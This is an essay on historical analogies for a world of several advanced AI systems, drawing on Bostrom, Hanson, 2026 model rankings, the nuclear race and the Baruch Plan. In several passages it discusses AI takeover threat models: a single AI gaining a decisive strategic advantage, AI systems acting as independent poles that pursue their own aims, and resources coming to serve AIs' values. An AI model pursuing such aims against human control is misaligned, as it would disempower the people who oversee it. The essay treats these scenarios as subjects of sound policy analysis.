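# Historical analogies for a world of several advanced AI systems: nuclear weapons, the balance of power, markets and industrial technology

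## What is a multipolar AI future?

A multipolar AI future is one in which several advanced AI systems, together with the firms and states behind them, hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar future, one actor holds power that the others cannot resist. The terms come from the study of international relations, where a pole is an actor strong enough that the others must take it into account. No world with several very powerful AI systems has existed yet, so people try to predict how one would work from historical analogies, such as the atomic bomb, the European balance of power, financial markets, and the spread of steam and electricity. How useful these analogies are depends a good deal on who the poles are.

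Writers distinguish unipolar from multipolar outcomes in different ways. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order a singleton if it has only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. Any outcome without a singleton is then multipolar. He thinks the first superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might form a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry by Raemon and Dakara on the forum LessWrong, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

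In *Event*, an invitation to a workshop on the subject, Katja Grace (2015) used a stricter definition, a society that continues to contain "a large number of similarly influential agents". Suppose one state had far better AI than anyone else and won most disputes, yet could not conquer its rivals. That world is multipolar under the looser definition, because nobody has taken over, but hardly under Grace's. Grace's definition is more useful for comparisons with history, because a claim that rivals balance one another assumes they are roughly similar in strength. Her definition leaves a wide middle ground, neither multipolar nor unipolar, where one leader is much stronger than the others but cannot subdue them.

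### States, firms and AI systems as poles

A pole can be a state that owns or commands advanced AI, a firm that builds it or, in principle, an AI system that pursues its own aims and has the means to defend them. The number of poles may depend on whether one counts states, firms or AI systems.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay about how states might come through the arrival of superintelligence, includes a story about a world that is multipolar among states but unipolar among AI systems. The nuclear-armed states agree to move all frontier AI development into a single complex of data centres, and inspections satisfy each of them that no other is secretly amassing power or smuggling out the model. The project then builds one superintelligence, designed to please all the governments at once. The history of treaties might help in judging whether the inspections would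 hold, but it is little help in judging whether the superintelligence would stay loyal to all its owners.

AI development today has several rival firms and one leading state. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average. The number of poles may also depend on how the copies of a model within a single company behave. A million copies that act together amount to one pole at most, but there could be many poles if the copies' aims diverge.

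Some writers use "multipolar" in a weaker sense than these. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argued in 2026 that the AI industry may become multipolar and fragmented, even though the United States and China remain firmly in the lead. Its reasons include defence spending, governments' wish not to depend on foreign suppliers, and a possible collapse in AI valuations that would shift attention from costly frontier models to cheaper open ones. Market share and some independence would then spread to more countries, but a country could gain both and still lack the power to block any action by the United States or China.

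### From Bostrom and Hanson to the 2015 workshop

Bostrom's book has one chapter on multipolar outcomes, which opens with an economic argument. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to these pages, summarizes it. If machines that can replace human workers arrive quickly and cheaply, in a world with little regulation and secure property rights, employers will not pay a person more than a machine costs. Wages will then fall to about that price, which may be less than a human needs to live on. Nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, which includes the AI. People who own some capital will become very rich, while those who own none will live on charity or redistribution.

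Programs can reproduce far faster than humans can. If every new mind draws on a common pool of resources, the lineages that copy themselves most will become the most common, and the population will grow until resources run short, as Malthus expected of humans. Bostrom says this pressure eases if parent programs must provide for their offspring from their own resources.

His historical analogy is the horse. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive for centuries, and then cars and tractors replaced them. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes, expects people to fare better than horses did. He thinks smart machines will always complement human labour, with doctors, for instance, becoming more like coaches and friends. The guide answers that machines have so far complemented human labour more than they have replaced it, but once a machine can do everything a person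 can, it is hard to see why anyone would pay the person more than the machine's running costs. Cowen's view therefore depends on people always wanting some work to be done by other people.

The economist Robin Hanson has been perhaps the most vocal advocate of the view that a multipolar outcome is more likely. His best-known scenario involves brain emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. An emulation would think much as the original person did, but its owner could copy it like any other program. Skilled workers would therefore be easy to duplicate, and a great many emulations would compete for work in an economy that social science already partly understands. Hanson also offered to spend three years working out a less exotic multipolar scenario, in which AI comes from the relatively steady accumulation of software. His proposal, which the grant-making foundation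 Open Philanthropy has published, aimed to predict what would happen and did not address what should happen.

Grace and Hanson brought these lines of thought together at a workshop in Berkeley on 26 January 2015. Grace worked at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. The workshop led to AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which Grace announced about two weeks later in *Multipolar research questions*. Several of the list's 31 suggestions are, in effect, requests for historical analogies.

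One suggestion was to assume that AI will develop like other software and see what follows from how smoothly software progresses, how far ahead the leading team tends to be, how often the lead changes, and whether a lead in one component produces a lead overall. Other entries covered similar questions about military, industrial and academic projects. Another suggestion was to find out whether methods from nuclear security and biological weapons control, such as detection systems, would work in a world of many AIs. The organisers marked both suggestions as concrete, probably meaning that they came with specific questions and feasible ways of answering them. Participants also asked about "lumpiness", meaning how unevenly success arrives. For example, they asked whether a team that built emulations years before anyone else would gain extreme influence and keep it.

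### The frontier in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks how often the leading AI model changes. Epoch AI compiles it by combining results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

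The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as a lead that had changed hands 17 times. The top model did change that often, but the leading firm changed less often. Of the six longest leads in Epoch's data, three (those of o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5) ended when OpenAI released a better model of its own. Epoch also counts even a slight rise in the top score as a change of lead. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, and each score had an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. A few firms have clearly stayed close to one another since early 2024, but it is harder to say how often one has actually overtaken another.

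The pattern continued in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166 on Epoch's index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led overall because of its results in mathematics, while Fable was ahead on software engineering by 167 to 164. This partly answers the workshop's question about components, since it shows that a firm can lead overall while trailing in a field as important as programming. Scores from different editions of the index should be compared with care because Epoch has changed the statistical model behind it, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains.

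Other rankings have different leaders. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, and Google's best model was eight points behind the leader. Within weeks Google had taken the lead and lost it again. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Then OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The commentator thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 kept first place only at its most expensive setting, and that one step lower the top models tied at 62.

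The Arena ranking, based on votes by users who don't know which model wrote each answer, is different again. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the last full week of November, Google took the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the next six. OpenAI had no model in the top ten, and the best Chinese model came 22nd.

These rankings put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at or near the frontier, though Meta's place here is based on users' votes. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) reports that the four released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November and 44 over the year. AI development therefore looks multipolar among firms. But a pole must be strong enough that others have to take it into account, and a benchmark measures only a model's performance on a test. All four firms are American, and a high score does not show whether a firm could refuse an order from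 the US government.

### Safer than one, or unstable?

People who expect several AI powers disagree about whether to welcome them. The organisers of the 2015 workshop recorded a common view that a multipolar world would be better in the long run than one under a single "unfriendly" AI. One reason is that nobody could correct a supreme actor whose aims or judgement were bad. With several actors, a bad one would have to contend with the others, and more than one set of values would shape the future. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* warns that a unipolar outcome would give a few people complete power over humanity, which could lead to a dictatorship that nobody can remove. It adds that the race to reach that outcome would leave little time for safety work.

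The essay gives the leading project a two-thirds chance of trying for a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance of trying for a multipolar one. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, at one in four for a unipolar attempt and three in four for a multipolar attempt. The chance of a tolerable unipolar world is therefore 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%, and the chance of a tolerable multipolar one is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%. The remaining 58% is catastrophe. These are one person's guesses, with no data or model behind them, but they distinguish which outcome the leaders will probably attempt from which is safer to attempt, and people easily confuse the two.

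The opposite view is that several powers would fight, degenerate, or soon become one. The same essay gives one argument for this view: while AI is quickly shifting the balance between nations, several groups might each gain a decisive advantage at different times, and it is implausible that none of them would use it to entrench itself. AI Impacts lists slower dangers: competition among AIs could select for an outcome that nobody wanted at the start, or most resources could end up serving the AIs' values. Hanson's world might not last either, because emulations would continue doing AI research and a later breakthrough could still produce a single winner, as one reader noted in the discussion under *Superintelligence 17*. Bostrom's chapter also discusses the possibility of a second transition.

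Much of this dispute depends on how suddenly AI capabilities improve. Another reader in that discussion objected that the argument for a single winner assumes a sudden leap, and that if superintelligence comes in small steps, no one may ever get far enough ahead to shut the others out. The seven-week leads on Epoch's index are consistent with gradual progress, but they come from a period when people still did most of the research, and automated research might widen the gaps.

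The two camps are also closer than they first appear. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* tells four stories of a multipolar outcome, and none of them has rival superintelligences simply continuing to compete. In two, states end up sharing a joint project. In the third, a state that has already won gives its advantage away. In the fourth, evenly matched rivals stay level until they reach a treaty that AI systems enforce. Even an author who prefers the multipolar outcome, then, does not count on rivals staying equal on their own. History does offer evidence about what has kept rivals equal and what has ended that equality.

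### The past cases

The evidence comes from four groups of cases. The first is nuclear weapons, a powerful new technology that states raced to build. The United States briefly had a monopoly, and decades of deterrence and arms control followed between states able to destroy one another. The second is the balance of power in Europe and elsewhere, where states armed and formed alliances to stop any one of them from dominating, sometimes at the expense of weaker neighbours. The third is markets, where automated systems already compete at speed and have at times crashed together or learned to keep prices high. The fourth is industrial technologies such as steam and electricity, which show how inventions spread from their first makers to everyone else, and how long that can take.

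## When does a past case support a conclusion about AI?

A historical analogy is an argument from a source case, such as the Cold War arms race, to a target case, here a world with several advanced AI systems. The reasoning is that because the two cases are alike in some known respects, the target case probably shares a further feature of the source case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found a general rule that separates good analogical arguments from bad ones. However, philosophers and psychologists have proposed several tests, and the most useful ones concern what caused the outcome in the source case.

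### Likenesses and causes

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments like Reid's in a two-column table, here with the Earth on the left and Mars on the right. Each row pairs similar features of the two planets, and each column shows the causal relations among one planet's features. Reid listed several similarities but gave no reason to think that having a moon or turning on an axis helps to produce life, so they are weak evidence for life on Mars.

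Hesse's own conditions, published in 1966, were strict. The two cases must share observable properties, and in the source case those properties must be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer in the target case. The target case must also not be known to lack anything essential to that connection.

Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning suggests that the causal condition is too strict for science in general. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity in his laboratory, and he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points. But he could test his prediction with an experiment. Nobody can run an experiment on a world with several advanced AI systems, so a comparison with AI needs a causal link.

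In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that a feature of one case carries over to another more credibly if it belongs to a connected system of relations that both cases share. One such feature is that each state arms because its rival has armed. Nuclear weapons and AI also both came out of scientific breakthroughs, but that similarity is not part of such a system, at least until someone connects it to an outcome.

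A closer match is not always better evidence. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that Mars could support life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars is more likely to have supported it. One has to know whether a shared feature helps to produce the outcome or makes it less likely.

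The philosopher Paul Bartha (2010) starts from the causes instead of the likenesses. He asks for a clear connection, in the source case, between the known likenesses and the inferred one, and for some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target case. For a claim about AI, his two conditions lead to four practical checks:

1. What mechanism produced the outcome in the source case?
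2. What conditions did the mechanism need?
3. Do those conditions hold for AI?
4. If they do not, what follows?

If a condition that held in the past case is missing for AI, that weakens the argument but does not prove the conclusion false, because something else might produce the same outcome.

### One case or many

Aristotle gave an early example of a historical analogy. To show that Athens should not fight its neighbour Thebes, he pointed to the Thebans' war against their neighbour Phocis, which had gone badly for them. He drew from this the general principle that fighting one's neighbours is an evil, then applied it to Athens. The weak step is generalising from one war to all wars between neighbours.

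A base rate would replace that step with a count of how many wars between neighbours ended badly for the side that started them. The count requires many cases and a defensible rule for which ones to include, but no explanation of the mechanism.

Arms races show how hard it can be to draw conclusions from past cases. In an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, James Lewis names three: the naval race between Britain and its European rivals that began in the late nineteenth century, the rearmament of the 1930s, and the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. World wars followed the first two but not the third. Three cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, and they are also the famous ones, so any arms race that ended quietly is missing. There is little choice but to study why war did or did not follow in each case.

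### How analogies affect judgement

On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to discuss whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. After George Ball argued against it, Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" He meant the 1938 conference at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Lodge reasoned that because Western passivity at Munich had led to a world war, passivity in Vietnam would lead to another.

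In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) asked whether leaders use historical analogies to make decisions or only to justify decisions they have already made. He interviewed a dozen former officials, read newly declassified documents, and tabulated the analogies that officials used most often in public and in private between 1950 and 1966. Officials who used analogies only to persuade the public would have had little reason to use them in private. Khong concluded that three analogies can account for America's choices: Munich, the Korean War, and Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 battle in which Vietnamese forces defeated the French. His evidence is good but not conclusive, because an adviser may also choose an analogy to win an argument in private.

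The comparison with Korea suggested that American troops could stop a communist takeover in Vietnam, as they had after North Korea invaded the South in 1950. According to American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011), outside communist powers directed the war in Korea, whereas the war in Vietnam had local roots. If that is right, the comparison fails because an army that can push back an invasion may be of little use against an insurgency that many local people support.

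Leaders have also applied the same past case to very different situations. Harry Truman saw the 1930s repeating in Korea in 1950, the British prime minister Anthony Eden likened Egypt's president Nasser to Hitler in 1956, and members of Ronald Reagan's administration invoked the 1938 Munich agreement over Nicaragua in the 1980s. Historical comparisons have not always pushed leaders towards force. In 1962 John F. Kennedy rejected an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, partly because he feared repeating the mistakes of 1914 and partly because he did not want the United States to carry out a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. He chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

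An experiment can separate the effect of an analogy from a preference that someone already holds. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students a description of an invented international crisis, with incidental details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. Students whose version recalled the Second World War favoured stronger intervention, although the details had no bearing on which policy was right.

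Using analogies in a more disciplined way seems to improve forecasts. Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* describes a procedure in which experts list as many past cases as they can, rate how similar each is to the present one, and match the past outcomes to the possible outcomes now. An administrator, not the expert, then derives the forecast. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested this procedure on decisions in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

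These results are encouraging, but the method was still wrong more often than right, and the experts in the 60% group may have been better forecasters to begin with. Confidence also didn't predict accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* gives figures from a companion study, in which 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate and 35 low-confidence ones were 41% accurate, though with so few forecasts the gap could be due to chance. For AI, this suggests asking people who know several past cases well, such as former arms-control negotiators, and giving little weight to how sure they sound.

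In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, recommended two steps before acting on an analogy. An official should first separate what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, then list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten likenesses between nuclear weapons and AI, among them catastrophic risk and great-power rivalry, and ten differences, among them that private firms lead AI development and that AI is becoming much cheaper. Counting them produces a tie, but Klyman and Piliero give some differences more weight than others. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can check whether it has gone past the level it needs for power. AI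 has no such threshold, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. This difference matters a great deal to the question of how to stop dangerous AI from spreading, but hardly at all to whether rivals will race to build it.

### What the nuclear case can offer

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear case. She searched two large databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and followed up their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations about AI. These rules are sensible for a review of lessons, but they probably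 bias the sample towards authors who found the comparison useful. A work that concluded only that the nuclear case was irrelevant would be less likely to qualify.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first proposals for international control. Others study strategy between rival powers, including deterrence, or the design of treaties and international bodies. The rest cover domestic safety regulation and usually draw on nuclear power rather than the bomb. They propose that AI developers show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, as nuclear regulators require of plant operators. They also study the nuclear industry's liability law and its systems for reporting accidents and near misses.

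The usual objections apply less to the domestic comparisons than to the others. Anyone who must pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, whether the accident involves a reactor, an aircraft or an AI model. Many of these papers also draw on aviation, medicine and finance. Several cases that share a mechanism are better evidence than one case, and this mechanism does not depend on AI resembling a nuclear weapon.

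Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against critics, who often dismiss it because the two technologies are so different. She argues that, even without close similarity, the comparison provides useful concepts and warnings about what will not work, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. She is right that none of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons in every way, but some still require the same mechanism to operate in both cases.

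Borrowing a concept from a past case needs the least justification. We can use the vocabulary of deterrence to ask whether rival AI powers could threaten each other's data centres, and the question makes sense even if the answer is no. Hatz's example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed condition in which states hold back from AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Taking the name and the idea from the nuclear case requires no evidence, but predicting that states would in fact hold back requires evidence that the threat would work on them.

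A past case is a warning about AI only if the mechanism behind it would also operate with AI. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and one explanation is that it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. That is a warning for AI only if a rival would see a similar plan the same way. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose study of the Manhattan Project is among the 43 works, uses Soviet spying on the project to argue that AI secrets would leak too, and that a leading team could not count on a long lead for its safety work. His argument assumes that spies could steal AI research about as easily as they stole bomb designs.

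Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a policy that worked for nuclear technology looks unlikely to work for AI because a condition is missing. This reasoning requires knowing why the policy worked and whether something else could replace the missing condition. Even if nuclear inspections succeeded because uranium is a physical material that inspectors can track, it may still be possible to inspect AI. Some authors propose tracking the chips instead.

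Anyone can propose that an international body control the most powerful AI without citing a precedent, but a precedent helps support the claim that governments might listen. Between 1944 and 1951, as Hatz recounts, influential people seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb. They had the world war in mind and, from August 1945, Hiroshima. Several writers she reviews note that there is no comparable consensus about the danger of AI. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that a shock can make radical ideas respectable, but weaker evidence that they will become respectable without one.

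### Who has used which comparison

Policymakers can choose from many analogies for AI. Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 by researchers at the University of Cambridge. Hatz, citing a 2023 survey by the governance scholar Matthijs Maas, gives the examples of fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain and nuclear fission. Nuclear comparisons have been the most prominent in policy debates, at least in those about catastrophic risk or international security.

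Several nuclear analogies for AI date from 2023. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for an IAEA for AI. In July, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), Vladimir Putin likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear programme of the 1940s. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. By March 2025, there were also proposals for a "CERN for AI",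 named after the physics laboratory that European states fund together.

These comparisons lead to very different policies. Someone who thinks of the Manhattan Project will want to build advanced AI first, someone who thinks of the IAEA will want inspections of everyone, including the leader, and someone who thinks of CERN will want to pool research. The choice between two nuclear dangers can matter too. According to CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, the harm from AI is more like a nuclear winter, with damage cascading through global systems in uncertain ways, than like the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack.

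Other writers reject nuclear analogies altogether and compare AI with industrial technologies such as electricity, because AI also has uses across the whole economy. On this view, the main question is how quickly firms and countries adopt AI, and who builds it first matters much less. Similarly, Lewis writes in his CEPA essay that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

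There is much less evidence that any of these comparisons changed a decision. McNamara argues that talk of an arms race intensifies competition by persuading leaders that a power that falls behind in AI will lose its standing. This is plausible, but he mainly shows leaders using the comparison, and they might have spent as much on AI without it. He attributes the United States' move from voluntary guidelines to binding safety rules in October 2023 partly to experts who had criticised the guidelines, and not to any analogy. To show that a comparison changed a decision, a historian would need private records of what officials said before they chose, like those Khong had for Vietnam.

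### Is AI an arms race?

The claim that AI is an arms race is a good one to test with the four checks, because people infer from it that the competition will escalate, that it could end in war, and that a treaty between governments is the way to stop it.

Fear drove past arms races. One state built weapons, its rival felt threatened and built more, and the first state responded in turn. For this to happen, governments had to control how many weapons they built, each side needed some idea of what the other had, and the weapons had to be dangerous enough that a rival's lead threatened a state's security.

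So far, governments do not control AI development in this way. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Firms respond to one another, as the rapid succession of leading models since 2024 suggests, but they compete mainly for customers and investors.

It is also hard to know who is ahead in AI. Lewis writes in his CEPA essay that anyone could count battleships or missiles, whereas selected statistics about AI can support almost any story. The rankings from late 2026, which put different firms in first place, support his point. But poor measurement does not necessarily ease competition. Americans periodically claimed to be falling behind the Soviet Union even when missiles could be counted, and a government that cannot measure its rival's AI may well assume the worst.

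Lewis is less convincing when he says that AI is a software tool and not a weapon. A system that can carry out a major cyberattack is a threat to other states, whatever its makers intended. Hatz reports that most scholars take a position in between. They do not consider AI competition as a whole an arms race, because the technology has so many nonmilitary uses, but they accept that an arms race could occur in its military applications.

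If most AI developers are racing for profit, a treaty that limits what governments stockpile would not change their main motive. Safety rules or liability laws that bind every competitor would suit the problem better, though they would have to apply to firms in more than one country. The race could still be dangerous. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, modelled a technology race that combines the fears of an arms race with the rewards of a patent race. They found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the risk if it leads developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

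The answer could also change. If governments come to believe they are in an arms race, they may take over the leading projects and run them for military advantage. AI would then meet the condition it now most clearly fails, partly because people had compared its development to an arms race.

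## What do the race for the bomb and the American monopoly show?

Nuclear weapons went from a theoretical possibility in 1938 to an American monopoly in 1945, which ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. People who expect a race to advanced AI look to those eleven years for clues about how carelessly the competitors would behave, what the winner could do with its lead, and whether it might agree to give up that lead.

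### The race and its secrets

Soon after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret and warned policymakers about the danger of a bomb. According to Hatz, Katja Grace studied his efforts in 2015 and concluded that they had limited or ambiguous success. His campaign probably encouraged later censorship and made physicists think harder about how others might use their work. But voluntary secrecy fails if even one laboratory that makes the same discovery publishes it.

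Britain was the first country to start a concerted bomb programme, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union soon followed, and Britain later sent its experts to join the Manhattan Project. Scientists on the project feared a German bomb, and that fear had helped to start the race, but the German programme never got far. Work on the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, partly because the war with Japan had not ended.

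Meanwhile the Soviet Union, then an ally, was learning about the project from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British contingent. The US government also published useful information. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the project had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to justify its cost and to mark the limits of what scientists could discuss in public. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem with the reactors at Hanford. Groves cut this from the second edition, but Soviet readers noticed the change when they compared the two.

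This knowledge helped, but the Soviet Union still had to build the factories. In 1946 it was struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale, and one historian estimates that its programme cost more than the American one.

### Four years without world rule

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was off by less than a year. Many other officials expected a much longer monopoly, and one American war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956.

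Several generals and writers wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted international control. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, called for the United States to threaten war. Someone who heard him speak recalled him arguing for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

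The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, and most of the reasons Zaidi and Dafoe give are practical. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic plants were far apart, and American planners knew too little to choose targets. A strike would probably have started a general war in which the much larger Soviet army occupied Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet people and at least hundreds of thousands among America's allies, though they admit they have no clear source for these figures.

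The American public was also tired of war and wanted the troops home. Some policymakers thought a surprise attack would violate American principles, and many believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. Overconfidence may have helped keep the peace too. Many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests, and credible news of Soviet progress might have strengthened the case for a strike.

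The bomb did not bring much diplomatic power either. Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a hard line with the Soviet Union, but by late 1945 he saw that the monopoly was not helping him in negotiations and turned to proposals for sharing control.

The monopoly is good evidence that the sole owner of a powerful weapon may be unable to dominate the world. It is weaker evidence about AI, because several of these obstacles might be missing. A cyberattack doesn't require bombers, and a developer can copy a trained model almost for free, though running many copies takes a lot of compute. But a leading state might still not know where its rivals keep their most important systems, and those rivals might retaliate with nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet army could have retaliated by occupying Europe.

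### The plans for international control

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee on international control under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity company. The committee asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to draft a plan. The consultants assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, because if states owned plants that could make bomb material, inspectors would have to catch every attempt to divert it.

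The consultants proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium mines and every plant with a military use. States could still run power stations and do research. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. It would also spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed.

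President Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the authority but changed several important clauses. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

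| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The UN authority owns and runs them | Private firms run them, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Plants with a military use | The authority owns them | The authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| First step | The UN sets up the authority, and the United States begins a phased transfer | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
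| American bombs | The United States hands them over last | The United States gives them up late and can keep making them for most of the process | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | A balance of plants among countries limits the damage | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | No change | No veto on atomic matters | The veto applies |

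The survey clause favoured the United States more than any other. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: American ignorance of its research and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States gave up anything. The United States could then have abandoned the agreement after learning a great deal at little loss to itself.

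Baruch cared most about abolishing the Security Council veto, which mattered much less. As Wallace and others argued, if a country broke the treaty, the other members could still go to war with it, whatever happened in the Council. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

The Soviet plan was just as one-sided. It would have required the United States to destroy its whole arsenal almost at once, and left only Soviet courts to punish Soviet cheating. Historians think Moscow proposed it for propaganda, without expecting Washington to accept. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect blocked it.

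### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think better drafting would not have saved the plan because it faced too many other obstacles. Any agreement had to proceed in stages, and each stage would help one side more than the other. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to defend Europe. Stalin had committed himself to building one and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda when the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945.

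Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a study for the research organisation RAND that Hatz reviews, put more weight on fairness. They think the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals in AI to reject similar terms.

The two accounts agree that the terms favoured the United States, but they suggest different remedies. If unfairness was the main problem, a leader in AI could improve its chances by making real concessions early, but if Stalin would have refused any terms, concessions would not have been enough. The evidence that he would have refused is fairly strong. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. This is only one official's recollection, but it fits Stalin's decision to press ahead with the bomb after August 1945. But nobody offered Stalin a plan under which the United States disarmed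 early and both sides accepted inspection, so nobody knows how he would have responded.

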